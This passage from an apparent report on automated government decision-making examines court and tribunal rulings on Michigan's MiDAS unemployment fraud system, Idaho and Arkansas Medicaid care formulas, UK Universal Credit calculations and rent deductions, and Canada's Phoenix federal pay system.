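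Ordinary appeals had already pointed to the problem. The Auditor General reported in February 2016 that only 8 per cent of appealed computer-made fraud findings had survived. Judges had reversed or dismissed 64 per cent and sent 22 per cent back to the agency, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so these cases alone could not show how the system treated everyone else. Few people appealed, and appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 per cent of the total.

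### Who switched it off

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that her staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, said he had repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice had gone "unheeded".

The Department of Labor's first letter on the subject in the court record is dated 4 September 2015, after the shutdown. In it, the department warned that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud, and that people must be able to rebut the allegation before any finding of fraud. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in federal rules. In November the department formally found that Michigan had violated federal law.

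After the automated findings ended, the agency continued to seize money, taking wages from Kristen Mendyk, another claimant in *Cahoo*, until July 2016. A separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, dealt with the older cases. In a settlement announced in early 2017, the state agreed to suspend collection of debts from the automated system and to review the findings. In *Unemployment insurance agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency emphasised that the settlement reflected many changes it had made since 2015. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

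By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The refunds returned what the state had taken, but did not compensate anyone for a bankruptcy, a damaged credit record or months without part of their wages. Two further lawsuits sought that compensation, one from the state and the other from individual officials and contractors.

### Bauserman: when the clock started, and whether the state must pay

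Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed 19,910 dollars. He protested on time, through the agency's website. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it returned his money.

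Bauserman's lawsuit was a proposed class action under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. Anyone suing the state for this kind of injury had to act within six months, and the first dispute was over when that period began. The agency argued that it began with its December 2014 notice, which would have made Bauserman three months late. He argued that it began when the agency took his refund, less than three months before he sued.

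The state's Court of Appeals agreed with the agency in 2017 and threw the case out. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, holding that a person suffers the harm when they first lose property. Under that rule, the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe could proceed. Broe had missed the agency's messages because it had sent them to an online account he no longer used. The court dismissed Karl Williams's claim because he had waited too long after losing his money.

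The agency then argued that nobody could claim damages for a breach of Michigan's due process clause, because the legislature had never provided for them and claimants had other remedies, such as appeals. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The majority reasoned that a right without a remedy is not a right. It held that courts can award damages against the state unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. It found the unemployment appeals system inadequate because appeals decide whether someone was entitled to benefits, while Bauserman was complaining about how the state had taken his money.

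Three judges dissented. Two of them argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages, and that the majority's test gave legislators little guidance about which remedies would be good enough. The objection has some merit, since damages come out of public money that legislators control. But Michigan's legislature had offered these claimants nothing beyond a refund, and without damages the state would have risked little by seizing money before checking its fraud findings.

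At that stage the judges had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. Three months later, in October 2022, the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars, and the case never went to trial. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) describes a "ratchet", in which welfare systems move towards control more easily than away from it. It cites MiDAS as evidence because a single administrative decision started the system but undoing it took nine years. However, most of those nine years came after the shutdown, and the claimants spent them arguing about whether they could sue at all.

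### Cahoo: the officials and the contractors

Cahoo and others sued 19 agency employees and three companies in federal court in March 2017. They relied on a federal statute that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while exercising state power.

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, refused to dismiss the case on this ground. The claimants alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits and seized money with no prior notice or hearing, and the court held that any reasonable official would have known from *Goldberg* that this was unlawful. The judges also observed that "MiDAS did not create itself" and rejected an attempt to blame the software.

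In December 2020 the trial judge refused to let the case proceed as a class action. Although the design fault was the same for everybody, whether a person had been denied due process depended partly on whether they had actually received the agency's messages, which differed from one person to the next. Suzette Heathcote, who had been waiting for the class action to succeed, then tried to take over as its representative, but the courts ruled that she was four years too late.

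The evidence about the four remaining claimants was also less clear than their complaint. Cahoo said she had not known about the accusation, but she admitted that she had deleted the agency's emails and left messages in her account unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. None of the four was receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. They lost money months or years later, when the agency took it from their refunds or wages.

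In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to give Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity. The majority said it did not make sense to let a computer find fraud or to spread income across a quarter. But it held that these four people had received questionnaires, notices and a right to several levels of appeal before the state took anything, and that no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. It chose not to decide whether the forms were unconstitutional. It added that it would have ruled the same way if staff had done everything by hand.

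The dissenting judge thought the loss occurred when MiDAS issued its finding, because the person was then disqualified and in debt. On her view, the only warning that counted was the questionnaire, which did not mention fraud. Her view fits the claimants' experience better, since a right of appeal does little for someone who learns of the accusation after the deadline. The majority answered that the two officials had not been shown to be responsible for how the agency delivered its letters.

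Treating the seizure as the moment of harm had opposite effects in the two lawsuits. It helped Bauserman because his six-month period began later. In *Cahoo*, the same idea defeated the claim against the officials because it meant that the notices had come before the loss.

The contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, could not claim qualified immunity. FAST had built the software, and CSG had advised on the project and managed it. Both said the agency had made all the decisions, but in a 2021 ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that a jury could find the contractors responsible.

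CSG had recommended averaging earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. The agency followed both recommendations, but ignored CSG's advice to tell people plainly that they were under suspicion and to have an examiner review the computer's recommendations. The judge thought it foreseeable that an agency would do what its expert adviser recommended, so CSG could not avoid a trial by arguing that it had no final say.

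FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that nothing prohibited automated findings at the time. The judge replied that Michigan law already required the agency's "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts, and that software was not a representative. FAST had also promised that its templates would meet certain legal requirements. The claims against the two companies were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023.

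### Idaho: a care budget from a secret formula

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. In Idaho it also pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in the community instead of an institution. Each year an assessor asked what a person could do alone and where they needed help. A formula called the budget tool assigned dollar amounts to certain answers and added them up. The person then had to plan their care within the total.

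A single answer can make a large difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that the formula starts at $15,000 a year and adds $4,000 for someone who needs help with eating and $9,000 for someone who needs supervision at night. A man with both needs gets $28,000. If next year's assessor records that he can be left alone at night, he gets $19,000, even if nothing about him has changed. To challenge the cut, he would need to know which answer caused it and how much that answer was worth.

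When budgets fell sharply after Idaho changed its method in 2011, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The case became a class action for about 4,000 people, and the court made the state disclose the formula.

In a 2017 interview with Jay Stanley of the national ACLU, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, the claimants' lawyer, Richard Eppink, described what his experts found. The state had derived the formula's weights from past participants' records, but had discarded about two-thirds of those records because of data entry errors and nonsensical entries. Discarding bad records is normal, but losing so many leaves a small sample that may not resemble the people whose budgets the formula will set. The experts also found basic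 statistical flaws in the formula's structure. The state's own tests had shown that the formula treated parts of Idaho differently.

Eppink was an advocate for one side, but the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, reached a similar conclusion. Early in the case he had stopped the state from cutting budgets without an adequate explanation, and a federal appeals court upheld that order in 2015. In March 2016 he went further and held that the budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which itself violated due process. He ordered the state to correct the tool, test it regularly, and give people better explanations and a workable way to appeal. Under a settlement in January 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets.

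The judge could not have reached that conclusion without the formula and the data behind it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) found a similar pattern across 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries. Among the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they got at least some access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they got none. Stewart cautions that stronger cases may be more likely to get access. The group without access is also very small. But the Idaho case shows how access can matter, because the claimants began by complaining about unexplained letters and ended with a ruling on the quality of the statistics.

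### Arkansas: a tool that fell on rule-making

Arkansas had a similar programme for older people and adults with physical disabilities. A nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed, up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state replaced the nurse's judgment with a tool called Resource Utilization Groups. Nurses still assessed each person, but software used about 60 of the items they recorded to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

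Colin Lecher of The Verge, a technology news site, reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. Scoring a three instead of a four on a few items could move a person to another group and reduce their care by dozens of hours a month. When people asked why, nurses told them that the computer had decided.

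Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal court in 2016 over the lack of proper notice. In 2017 it sued again, in state court, on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients, this time under the Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The Department of Human Services had published a proposal to reorganise its home care programmes, but had not told the public in its notice that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment.

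Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily blocked the use of the tool on the claimants, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order in November 2017. The claimants had to show that they were likely to win on the rule-making argument and that they would suffer harm that money could not later repair. Going without care counted as such harm. In May 2018 Griffen ruled that the department had not properly adopted the rule and barred it from using the tool. Within days the department tried to bring the tool back through an emergency rule, and he blocked that too.

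None of this required proof that the formula gave wrong results, but the litigation showed that it did. When the claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, pressed witnesses to explain particular scores, it emerged that a software company had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes. The state's software had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and reduced hours for most of them. Neither the department nor its contractor had noticed.

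From January 2019 the state used a new assessment, run by the company Optum, and standards that allot minutes to tasks such as bathing and dressing. This method is easier to follow because people can see how much time the state has allowed for each task and dispute it. But care hours still depend on a standard scale, and people whose needs do not fit it can still get too few hours.

### What each claim had to prove

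| Lawsuit | What the claimants had to show | Did accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|
| *Bauserman* | The state took their property without a fair process, and they sued within six months of losing it | Not for the claim itself, though it could affect the damages |
| *Cahoo*, against officials | The officials were personally responsible for violating a right that earlier cases had clearly established | Only as evidence that the process was risky |
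| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | The state cut benefits without adequate notice or a fair appeal, and the formula was too unreliable to be lawful | Yes, for the second point |
| *Ledgerwood* | The department adopted the tool without the public notice that the law required | No |

Mendyk's case in Michigan shows that the state could have been right about her and still have treated her unlawfully. She conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly, and in her bankruptcy case she signed an agreement admitting fraud, although she maintained that it had been a mistake. The judge in *Cahoo* held that her admissions might reduce any damages but did not defeat her claim.

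If a court faults only an agency's procedure, the agency can correct it and reach the same result, for example by writing a better letter that demands the same sum, or by holding the public consultation it skipped and then adopting the same formula. Arkansas chose a different method after losing, but Griffen's ruling did not require it to. Doctors and disability groups might have criticized the department's plan in a public consultation, but they would probably not have caught the diabetes error, because it was in the software, not the rule.

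Claimants often choose the procedural argument because it is easier to prove. Legal Aid needed the department's published notice to show that the department had not mentioned the tool. The ACLU needed the formula, the underlying data and statistical experts, and it got its ruling on the formula four years after it sued. The procedural argument also protected people sooner, as the claimants in *Ledgerwood* had a court order within weeks of filing.

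## Britain: Universal Credit, pay dates and automatic deductions

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, including many who have jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to calculate each month's award. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally by not correcting the way it counted some people's wages. In October 2021 the same court rejected a similar challenge from a woman who was losing far more money. In January 2025 the High Court ruled against the DWP's practice of approving landlords' requests for part of a tenant's benefit without first asking the tenant.

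### How a weekend can cost a worker £184

When an employer pays its staff, it reports the payments to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the DWP. The DWP calculates the benefit over one-month assessment periods, which start on the day of the month when the person first claimed and normally keep the same dates throughout the claim. The software counts the earnings the tax authority reports in each period, or zero if it reports none, and the DWP pays the benefit within a week of the period's end.

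Parents, and people whose health limits their ability to work, can earn a certain amount each month, called the work allowance, before their benefit falls. In 2020 the allowance was £292 for a single parent who also received help with housing costs, and each pound earned above it reduced the benefit by 63 pence.

Hannah, an invented single mother, would receive £1,000 a month in Universal Credit if she had no earnings. Her employer pays her £800 on the last day of each month, or on the previous working day if the banks are closed. She first claimed on the 31st, so each of her assessment periods begins on the last day of a month. 31 May 2020 was a Sunday, so her employer paid her on Friday 29 May.

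| Assessment period | Wages counted | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April to 30 May | £1,600 (paid on 30 April and 29 May) | £176 |
| 31 May to 29 June | None | £1,000 |
| 30 June to 30 July | £800 (paid on 30 June) | £680 |

If the May wage had arrived on 31 May, Hannah would have received £680 for each of the first two periods, £1,360 in total. Instead, she receives £1,176. The £184 difference is 63 per cent of the work allowance, which she could not use in the period without wages and cannot carry over. She also has to get through June on the wage paid on 29 May and a benefit payment of £176.

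A worker with Hannah's dates would have had four periods without wages in 2018, according to a table in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). At 2020 rates, that would cost her £736 a year. Her sister, doing the same job for the same pay, would lose nothing if she had claimed in the middle of the month.

In its guidance, the tax authority tells employers who pay early to report the usual pay date. Doing so would have prevented Hannah's loss. But many employers did not follow the guidance, and it might not have helped people whose contracts set their pay date as the last working day of the month.

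### Why the failure to fix it was irrational

Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, and three other single mothers took the DWP to court in 2018. Johnson estimated that she lost about £500 a year. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. Claire Woods wanted to become an occupational therapist, which required experience in the National Health Service. She took jobs at a livestock auction and a café instead because the health service pays on the last working day of the month.

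They had few ways to avoid the problem. Two asked their employers to change the pay date, but both employers refused. Woods closed her claim and made a new one, but the DWP gave her the same dates because only a gap of more than six months would have reset them.

The claimants won in the High Court in January 2019 because the judges read the regulations as allowing an adjustment when a wage belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading. Lady Justice Rose held that the regulations required the DWP to count wages when they arrived, so that a computer could calculate awards without an official deciding which period each payment belonged to. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a commentary on the case, Meers attributes the problem to the design of the computer system. But on the Court of Appeal's reading, the software applied the regulations correctly, so testing it against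 them would have found no error.

The claimants therefore had to show that leaving the regulations unchanged was irrational, meaning that no reasonable minister could have made that choice. Claimants rarely meet this test. The DWP conceded that the effect on these women was arbitrary and served no policy purpose, but said that a benefit for millions of people needs simple rules, which will always produce some hard cases.

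Rose accepted the general point but found that it did not apply here. The problem was predictable, might affect 85,000 claimants and would recur for as long as they received the benefit. It also gave people a reason to turn down work, even though the government had introduced Universal Credit to encourage work. She found no evidence that ministers had ever considered the problem and decided to accept it.

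### The cost of changing the software

The DWP's other main argument was that a correction would cost too much. By September 2018 the department had spent £1.3 billion on the computer system and expected to spend another £1 billion to finish it. One official said that letting the software change assessment periods would require a complete rebuild costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost of a new version of the calculator at about £7.35 million, not counting the savings lost through delay. Correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half and might introduce new mistakes.

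Rose thought the software could be changed. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead, so a program could recognise two similar wages at the end of a period and move the second into the next one. The DWP had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". Officials had also told a minister in 2012 that they were working on ways to flag large changes in earnings, because of concern that claimants might manipulate their pay to get more benefit.

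This was a bold finding, because the claimants had called a payroll specialist but no software expert, and Rose relied on common sense about what such a system must be able to do. She was right that a solution existed, since the government produced one within four months.

The court granted a narrow remedy. It declared the calculation unlawful for monthly-salaried employees who had claimed on or around their normal pay day, and left the DWP to decide how to fix it. Lord Justice Underhill, who agreed with Rose, added that the ruling did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit more generally.

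Three days later a minister told Parliament that the DWP would not appeal, according to Streetguide's *Universal Credit* (2020). The DWP pointed out in a written answer on Parallel Parliament that the judgment set no deadline. On 20 October 2020 it put forward regulations that let it move a wage into a different assessment period, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. This was 30 months after the first claims reached the court and more than seven years after the original regulations.

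An opposition MP asked in December whether people would be compensated for past losses. The answer, in Streetguide's *Universal Credit* (2020), explained how the DWP would treat such cases in future. People could still appeal individually, but to do so they had to know that they had lost money. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a tribunal cancelled four decisions about one claimant's benefit and told the DWP to make them again. The earliest dated from February 2020, before the Court of Appeal's ruling.

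### Why a claimant who lost more money lost her case

Sharon Pantellerisco was a paid carer for her grandmother, who had dementia. She worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour, and her employer paid her every four weeks. In *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered the benefit cap, which limited her household's benefits to £1,666.67 a month.

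The cap does not apply to people who earn enough. In 2019 they had to receive, in each assessment period, a month's pay for 16 hours a week at the minimum wage. Pantellerisco worked exactly those hours but still fell short:

- **Required earnings:** 16 hours × £8.21 × 52 weeks ÷ 12 months = £569.23
- **Her pay for four weeks:** 16 hours × £8.21 × 4 weeks = £525.44

In 11 months out of 12 she was about £44 short, and the cap cut her benefit by about £490 each time. In the other month she received two payments and the cap did not apply. Over a year she lost about £5,400, more than ten times Johnson's estimate of her own loss.

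A High Court judge ruled for Pantellerisco in July 2020, reasoning that her case was even stronger than Johnson's. He thought the DWP could correct the calculation by using information employers already gave the tax authority about how often they paid each worker.

The Court of Appeal overturned his decision. Underhill, who gave the main judgment, said that Pantellerisco's case resembled Johnson's only superficially. Johnson's monthly salary sometimes arrived in the wrong month because the banks were closed, and the DWP could correct this without changing the monthly system. Pantellerisco was paid every four weeks, so her pay cycle never matched the calendar month. To help her, the DWP would have had to count wages she had earned but not yet received. It had deliberately based the system on money actually received, and both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations.

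In both cases the court accepted the value of a simple automated system, which saves money on administration and lets the DWP adjust an award within days of a change in someone's circumstances. In *Johnson* this did not help the department, because Rose found that the software could make the correction automatically. In *Pantellerisco*, Underhill thought the difficulty went beyond programming. Carol Krahé, a DWP official, had warned that any change would have to cope with fluctuating pay and with people with several jobs on different pay cycles. Underhill noted that she had not developed these concerns in detail, but held that they showed a real risk to the system's reliability.

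The distinction is coherent, but the DWP had to prove much less the second time. It gave detailed cost estimates in *Johnson* and lost, whereas a short statement of general concerns was enough in *Pantellerisco*. Pantellerisco's lawyers also had no precise solution. When the judges asked for one, her barrister proposed counting hours worked, as an earlier benefit had done, but the court considered this a wholesale departure from government policy. The correction Johnson needed was easy to describe using a calendar, but it is much harder for a claimant to design a workable change to a system that only the department understands.

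Underhill acknowledged that the effect was serious and hoped the DWP would find a solution. By then Pantellerisco had solved her problem by moving to an employer that paid her monthly for the same hours and hourly rate.

### Payments to landlords without asking the tenant

Universal Credit can include money for rent, which tenants normally receive and pay to their landlord. The DWP can instead pay it directly to the landlord, and can deduct further money from the tenant's benefit to pay off arrears. The law allows the DWP to redirect the rent money only if this appears necessary to protect the claimant or certain members of their household.

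In March 2024 the DWP began paying part of Nathan Roberts's benefit to his landlord, which had reported that he was in arrears. Nobody had asked Roberts, who disputed the debt and was about to move out. He wrote to the DWP repeatedly and twice threatened to sue, but it refunded the money, more than £500, only after he started a claim for judicial review. This account comes from his barristers' chambers, Garden Court North, in *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* (2025).

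The DWP treated councils and other social landlords with access to its online portal as "trusted partners". Its internal guidance said their requests to redirect rent could be "granted without further investigation". An official entered the landlord's information into a program, which showed what the outcome should be. Tenants of social landlords found out afterwards and could ask for a reconsideration, which might take 50 days or more, according to Nearly Legal's *No deductions without prior warning* (2025). The DWP approved tens of thousands of landlords' requests a year, and tenants could lose up to a fifth of their basic monthly allowance, according to a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer, *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful*.

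On 16 January 2025 Mr Justice Fordham ruled that this was unfair and therefore unlawful. Bindmans' *The High Court finds another DWP benefits deduction scheme is unlawful* (2025), written by Roberts's solicitors, quotes his reasoning. A tenant may know that the rent is not due, that they have already paid it or that they are about to leave. Withholding rent may be a tenant's only way to get repairs done, and the DWP could unknowingly deprive them of it. The payments were supposed to protect tenants, yet the DWP heard only from landlords, whose interests might differ. As in the American cases about notice, Roberts did not have to prove that the program was usually wrong.

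The DWP had no document telling officials that they need not contact tenants. Fordham concluded from how the program worked in practice that the department was directing officials to decide without contacting tenants. Garden Court North suggests that claimants may therefore need to request details of how a program works as well as written policies.

Even the DWP struggled to explain the process. It gave the court four accounts, the last after the hearing. The first left out something important while the department was arguing that the case should not go to a full hearing. In Australia, two agencies had misunderstood how their software fitted the law on job seekers' payments, whereas the DWP did not have an accurate description of its own procedure.

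### What the department changed

Bindmans notes that the DWP had already lost a similar case in the Court of Appeal over deductions from an older benefit to pay utility companies and others. The department continued to defend its treatment of tenants on Universal Credit. In November 2024, shortly before the hearing in Roberts's case, it told the court that it had begun notifying claimants of their right to challenge direct payments.

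A fuller change came in December 2025, almost 11 months after the ruling. Under the new guidance, a tenant has 14 days to object to rent being paid directly to the landlord and supply evidence, and an official must decide whether to approve the landlord's request. The housing charity Shelter's guide, *Direct payment of housing costs to landlords*, describes the limit as seven days to object and seven more to send evidence. Tenants who miss a message in their online account could still lose the chance to object.

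The ruling did not automatically undo earlier decisions, as the High Court's *Shakoor v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026) shows. Debbie Shakoor moved into a council bungalow in May 2024. The next day the DWP arranged to pay the £575.38 a month for her rent directly to the council. She objected at once, and an employee told her by phone that they could see no correspondence about arrears. The DWP still refused to give her a formal decision with reasons.

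On the day Shakoor filed her claim in August, the DWP asked her to prove that she no longer had debt problems. It confirmed the arrangement early the next morning. The DWP later admitted that the May decision was unlawful but argued that this review had put matters right. Shakoor represented herself and won in March 2026. The judge found no persuasive evidence that the reviewer had asked whether the arrangement was necessary to protect her. He declared the original decision unlawful but did not order the DWP to issue new reasons. Shakoor had not asked him to cancel the arrangement, so the council was still receiving the money.

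### The fraud models and the Information Commissioner

Johnson could see what had happened to her by comparing her payslips with her assessment periods, and Roberts could see the deductions. But someone whom a DWP fraud model selects for a check may notice only that a payment is late. The department has disclosed little about how its models work, so that person would struggle to know whether they had grounds for a legal claim. None of these rulings required the DWP to reveal more about the models.

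The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, looked at algorithms in the welfare system and published its conclusions in January 2023. It consulted software suppliers, a sample of local authorities and the DWP. It found no evidence that the algorithms had harmed claimants or cost them money, and understood that officials were meaningfully involved before any final decision about benefits. Many suppliers said they used simple algorithms, rather than artificial intelligence, to reduce paperwork.

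These conclusions depended heavily on what agencies and suppliers said about their own systems. Roberts's case gives reason for caution, because the DWP repeatedly had to correct its description of a much simpler program. An official was also involved in every landlord's request, but the process gave that official no reason to ask the tenant anything.

The DWP has since found disparities between groups in its Advances Model, which scores requests for advance payments. Such disparities may be justified, so they do not prove unlawful discrimination, and they do not show how many people wrongly lost money. But even a check that ends in the claimant's favour can delay an advance, and people usually ask for one because they cannot wait for their first regular payment.

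## Canada: the Phoenix pay system

Canada has paid its federal public servants through software called Phoenix since 2016. From the start, Phoenix underpaid some, overpaid others and left some unpaid. Employees could see the errors on payday, most had a union, and the government admitted that the project had failed. In September 2025, 133,619 employees still had overdue pay changes.

### One new system and one pay centre

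In 2009 the government began two projects. The first replaced a 40-year-old pay system used by 101 departments and agencies. The second moved pay services for 46 of them, which employed about 70 per cent of federal workers, to a single Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. According to Government of Canada Publications' *Report 1, Phoenix pay problems*, the work took seven years and cost 310 million Canadian dollars. The departments cut about 1,200 pay positions, and 550 positions at the Pay Centre replaced them.

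A federal employee's pay can change because of overtime, shift work, parental leave or an acting appointment (temporary work in a higher post). Infotel (2017) counted 80,000 pay rules and 200 custom additions to Phoenix to handle them.

The executives in charge of Phoenix cancelled a pilot that would have shown whether the system was ready, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*. They had put schedule and budget ahead of functionality. At launch, the software could not process requests for retroactive pay, which employees are owed when a new collective agreement raises wages from an earlier date. Audit passages in Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’* show that the responsible department, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), knew about many of the critical weaknesses before launch.

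### How a late form becomes a wrong payment

A change in pay goes through several hands, as the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* sets out:

1. The employee or a manager sends a form to the Pay Centre by post, email or fax.
2. The employee's department enters data in its own personnel system, which passes them to Phoenix.
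3. A pay advisor at the centre processes the request and enters more data.
4. Phoenix calculates the pay.
5. The department reviews the result and authorises payment.

If an employee starts unpaid leave in May but her form arrives in July, Phoenix keeps paying her full wages for two months because it has no record of the leave. If a form for an acting appointment arrives late, Phoenix underpays the employee instead. Universal Credit also depends on employers' payroll data, but with Phoenix the state is the employer and supplies the data itself.

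*Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a Public Services and Procurement Canada briefing for a parliamentary hearing, attributes about 70 per cent of overpayments to late entry or processing. Delay also makes a case harder to correct, so old cases take up time that advisors need for new ones.

### What the Auditor General found

The Auditor General examines the government's performance for Parliament and, like an ombudsman, can recommend changes but not order them. The office can also examine pay records for the whole workforce.

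The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2018) reported that about 30 per cent of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, and 51 per cent had them a year later. By June 2017, over 494,500 pay requests were outstanding, and unresolved errors came to more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments combined.

According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems*, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it better. The radio station CFRA reported that just under 49,000 employees had been waiting more than a year. At the time, the government expected to spend $540 million on repairs, more than the $210 million it had hoped to save.

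In 2018 the Auditor General called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure". The *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (2018) adds that the audit could establish how the project failed but not why nobody had stopped it.

### A 2016 overpayment and a 2022 letter

Pascal Lafontaine, a correctional officer, received two deposits each payday for part of 2016. The second was marked "acting", although he held no acting post. He tried to have the extra payments stopped that year and later made a table of them from his payslips.

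In July 2022 the Pay Centre wrote to claim the money back. The letter appears in *Union of Canadian Correctional Officers v. Treasury Board* (2025), a ruling by the Federal Public Sector Labour Relations and Employment Board, which hears disputes between the federal government and its staff.

| Item in the letter | Before deductions | After deductions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May to 1 June 2016, "salary adjustment" | $612.50 | $532.94 |
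| 19 May to 1 June 2016, 80 hours | $2,276.83 | $1,981.07 |
| 2 June to 2 November 2016, 880 hours | $25,045.15 | $21,791.77 |
| Already recovered | | −$276.43 |
| **Balance claimed** | | **$24,029.35** |

If Lafontaine did not reply within four weeks, the Pay Centre would take $2,002.45 from each of his next 12 pays, about 62 per cent of his salary before tax. If he acknowledged the debt, he could repay $322.16 per pay, which would take almost three years. He could also dispute the claim, which he did because he calculated that it was almost $7,000 too high.

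The letter listed cheque numbers that Lafontaine could not find in his bank records. They were actually transaction numbers generated by Phoenix. He testified in September 2023 that the Pay Centre had not contacted him about his objection, though it had not begun deductions either.

Other officers had similar trouble. The Pay Centre told Maryse Perreault that she owed $24,599.82, then more than $25,500, then $24,652 and finally more than $29,000. Benoit Gervais had received an emergency advance of over $1,700 after he was paid nothing on a payday in 2016. The prison service asked for the advance back, but he could find no sign that it had ever paid him the missing wages.

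### Why the dispute went to a labour board

Under section 236 of the *Federal Public Sector Labour Relations Act*, a federal employee's right to file a grievance, a formal complaint to the employer, replaces the right to sue over terms of employment. Employees who can file a grievance therefore largely can't bring class actions like the one over Robodebt. If the employer rejects a grievance about pay, the employee can take it to the Board, and courts can review the Board's decision.

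A union can also file a policy grievance against a general practice. This covers more people than one employee's case, but the Board cannot award anyone money if employees could have filed individual grievances on the same issue. In that situation, it can only interpret the collective agreement, declare a breach and tell the employer how to apply the agreement.

The correctional officers' union filed a policy grievance in August 2022 over how the government was recovering overpayments. Under the 2018 rules, recovery could not begin until an advisor had reconciled the employee's pay file, which means checking all its transactions to establish what the person owed. In October 2021 the Treasury Board, the legal employer, changed the procedure because the time limit for recovering money paid in 2016 was approaching. The Pay Centre would now ask employees to acknowledge debts before reconciling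 their files.

The employer argued that it had a duty to taxpayers to recover the money, and said that before taking any, it would reconcile the file of anyone who acknowledged a debt and review the transaction if an employee disputed it. In November 2025 Amélie Lavictoire, who decided the case for the Board, accepted that the employer could recover real overpayments and could change its procedure to protect that right. But the collective agreement entitled officers to the correct pay for their work, so the employer first had to verify that a debt existed and that the amount was right. If an officer did not reply to the letter, nothing indicated that anyone would check the file before deductions began.

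As with Robodebt, employees had to disprove a figure that the state had not properly checked. But many of the Phoenix overpayments were real, and the dispute was often about the amount.

Lavictoire also found the change unreasonable because the earlier, more careful method was available. This part of her reasoning is less convincing, because reconciliation needed time and staff, and keeping the old method might have left the government unable to recover some debts. She answered that the employer's only witness had not said the old method would have made it impossible to manage public money properly.

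She also criticised the letters, nearly all of which omitted the fact that acknowledging a debt could restart the time limit for collecting it. An employee could therefore give the government more time without knowing it.

The Board declared the recovery process inconsistent with the collective agreement. It did not order refunds or forbid further letters, partly because of evidence that the Pay Centre had since changed how it communicated with employees. The ruling came almost 39 months after the union filed its grievance, and most of the related individual grievances had been on hold until then.

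### Old debts and damages

Lavictoire did not decide when a debt becomes too old to recover. Federal law applies the time limit of the province where a claim arises, or six years if it arises "otherwise than in a province". In 2020 the Board applied the six-year limit to an overpayment because it thought federal employees should face the same rule across Canada.

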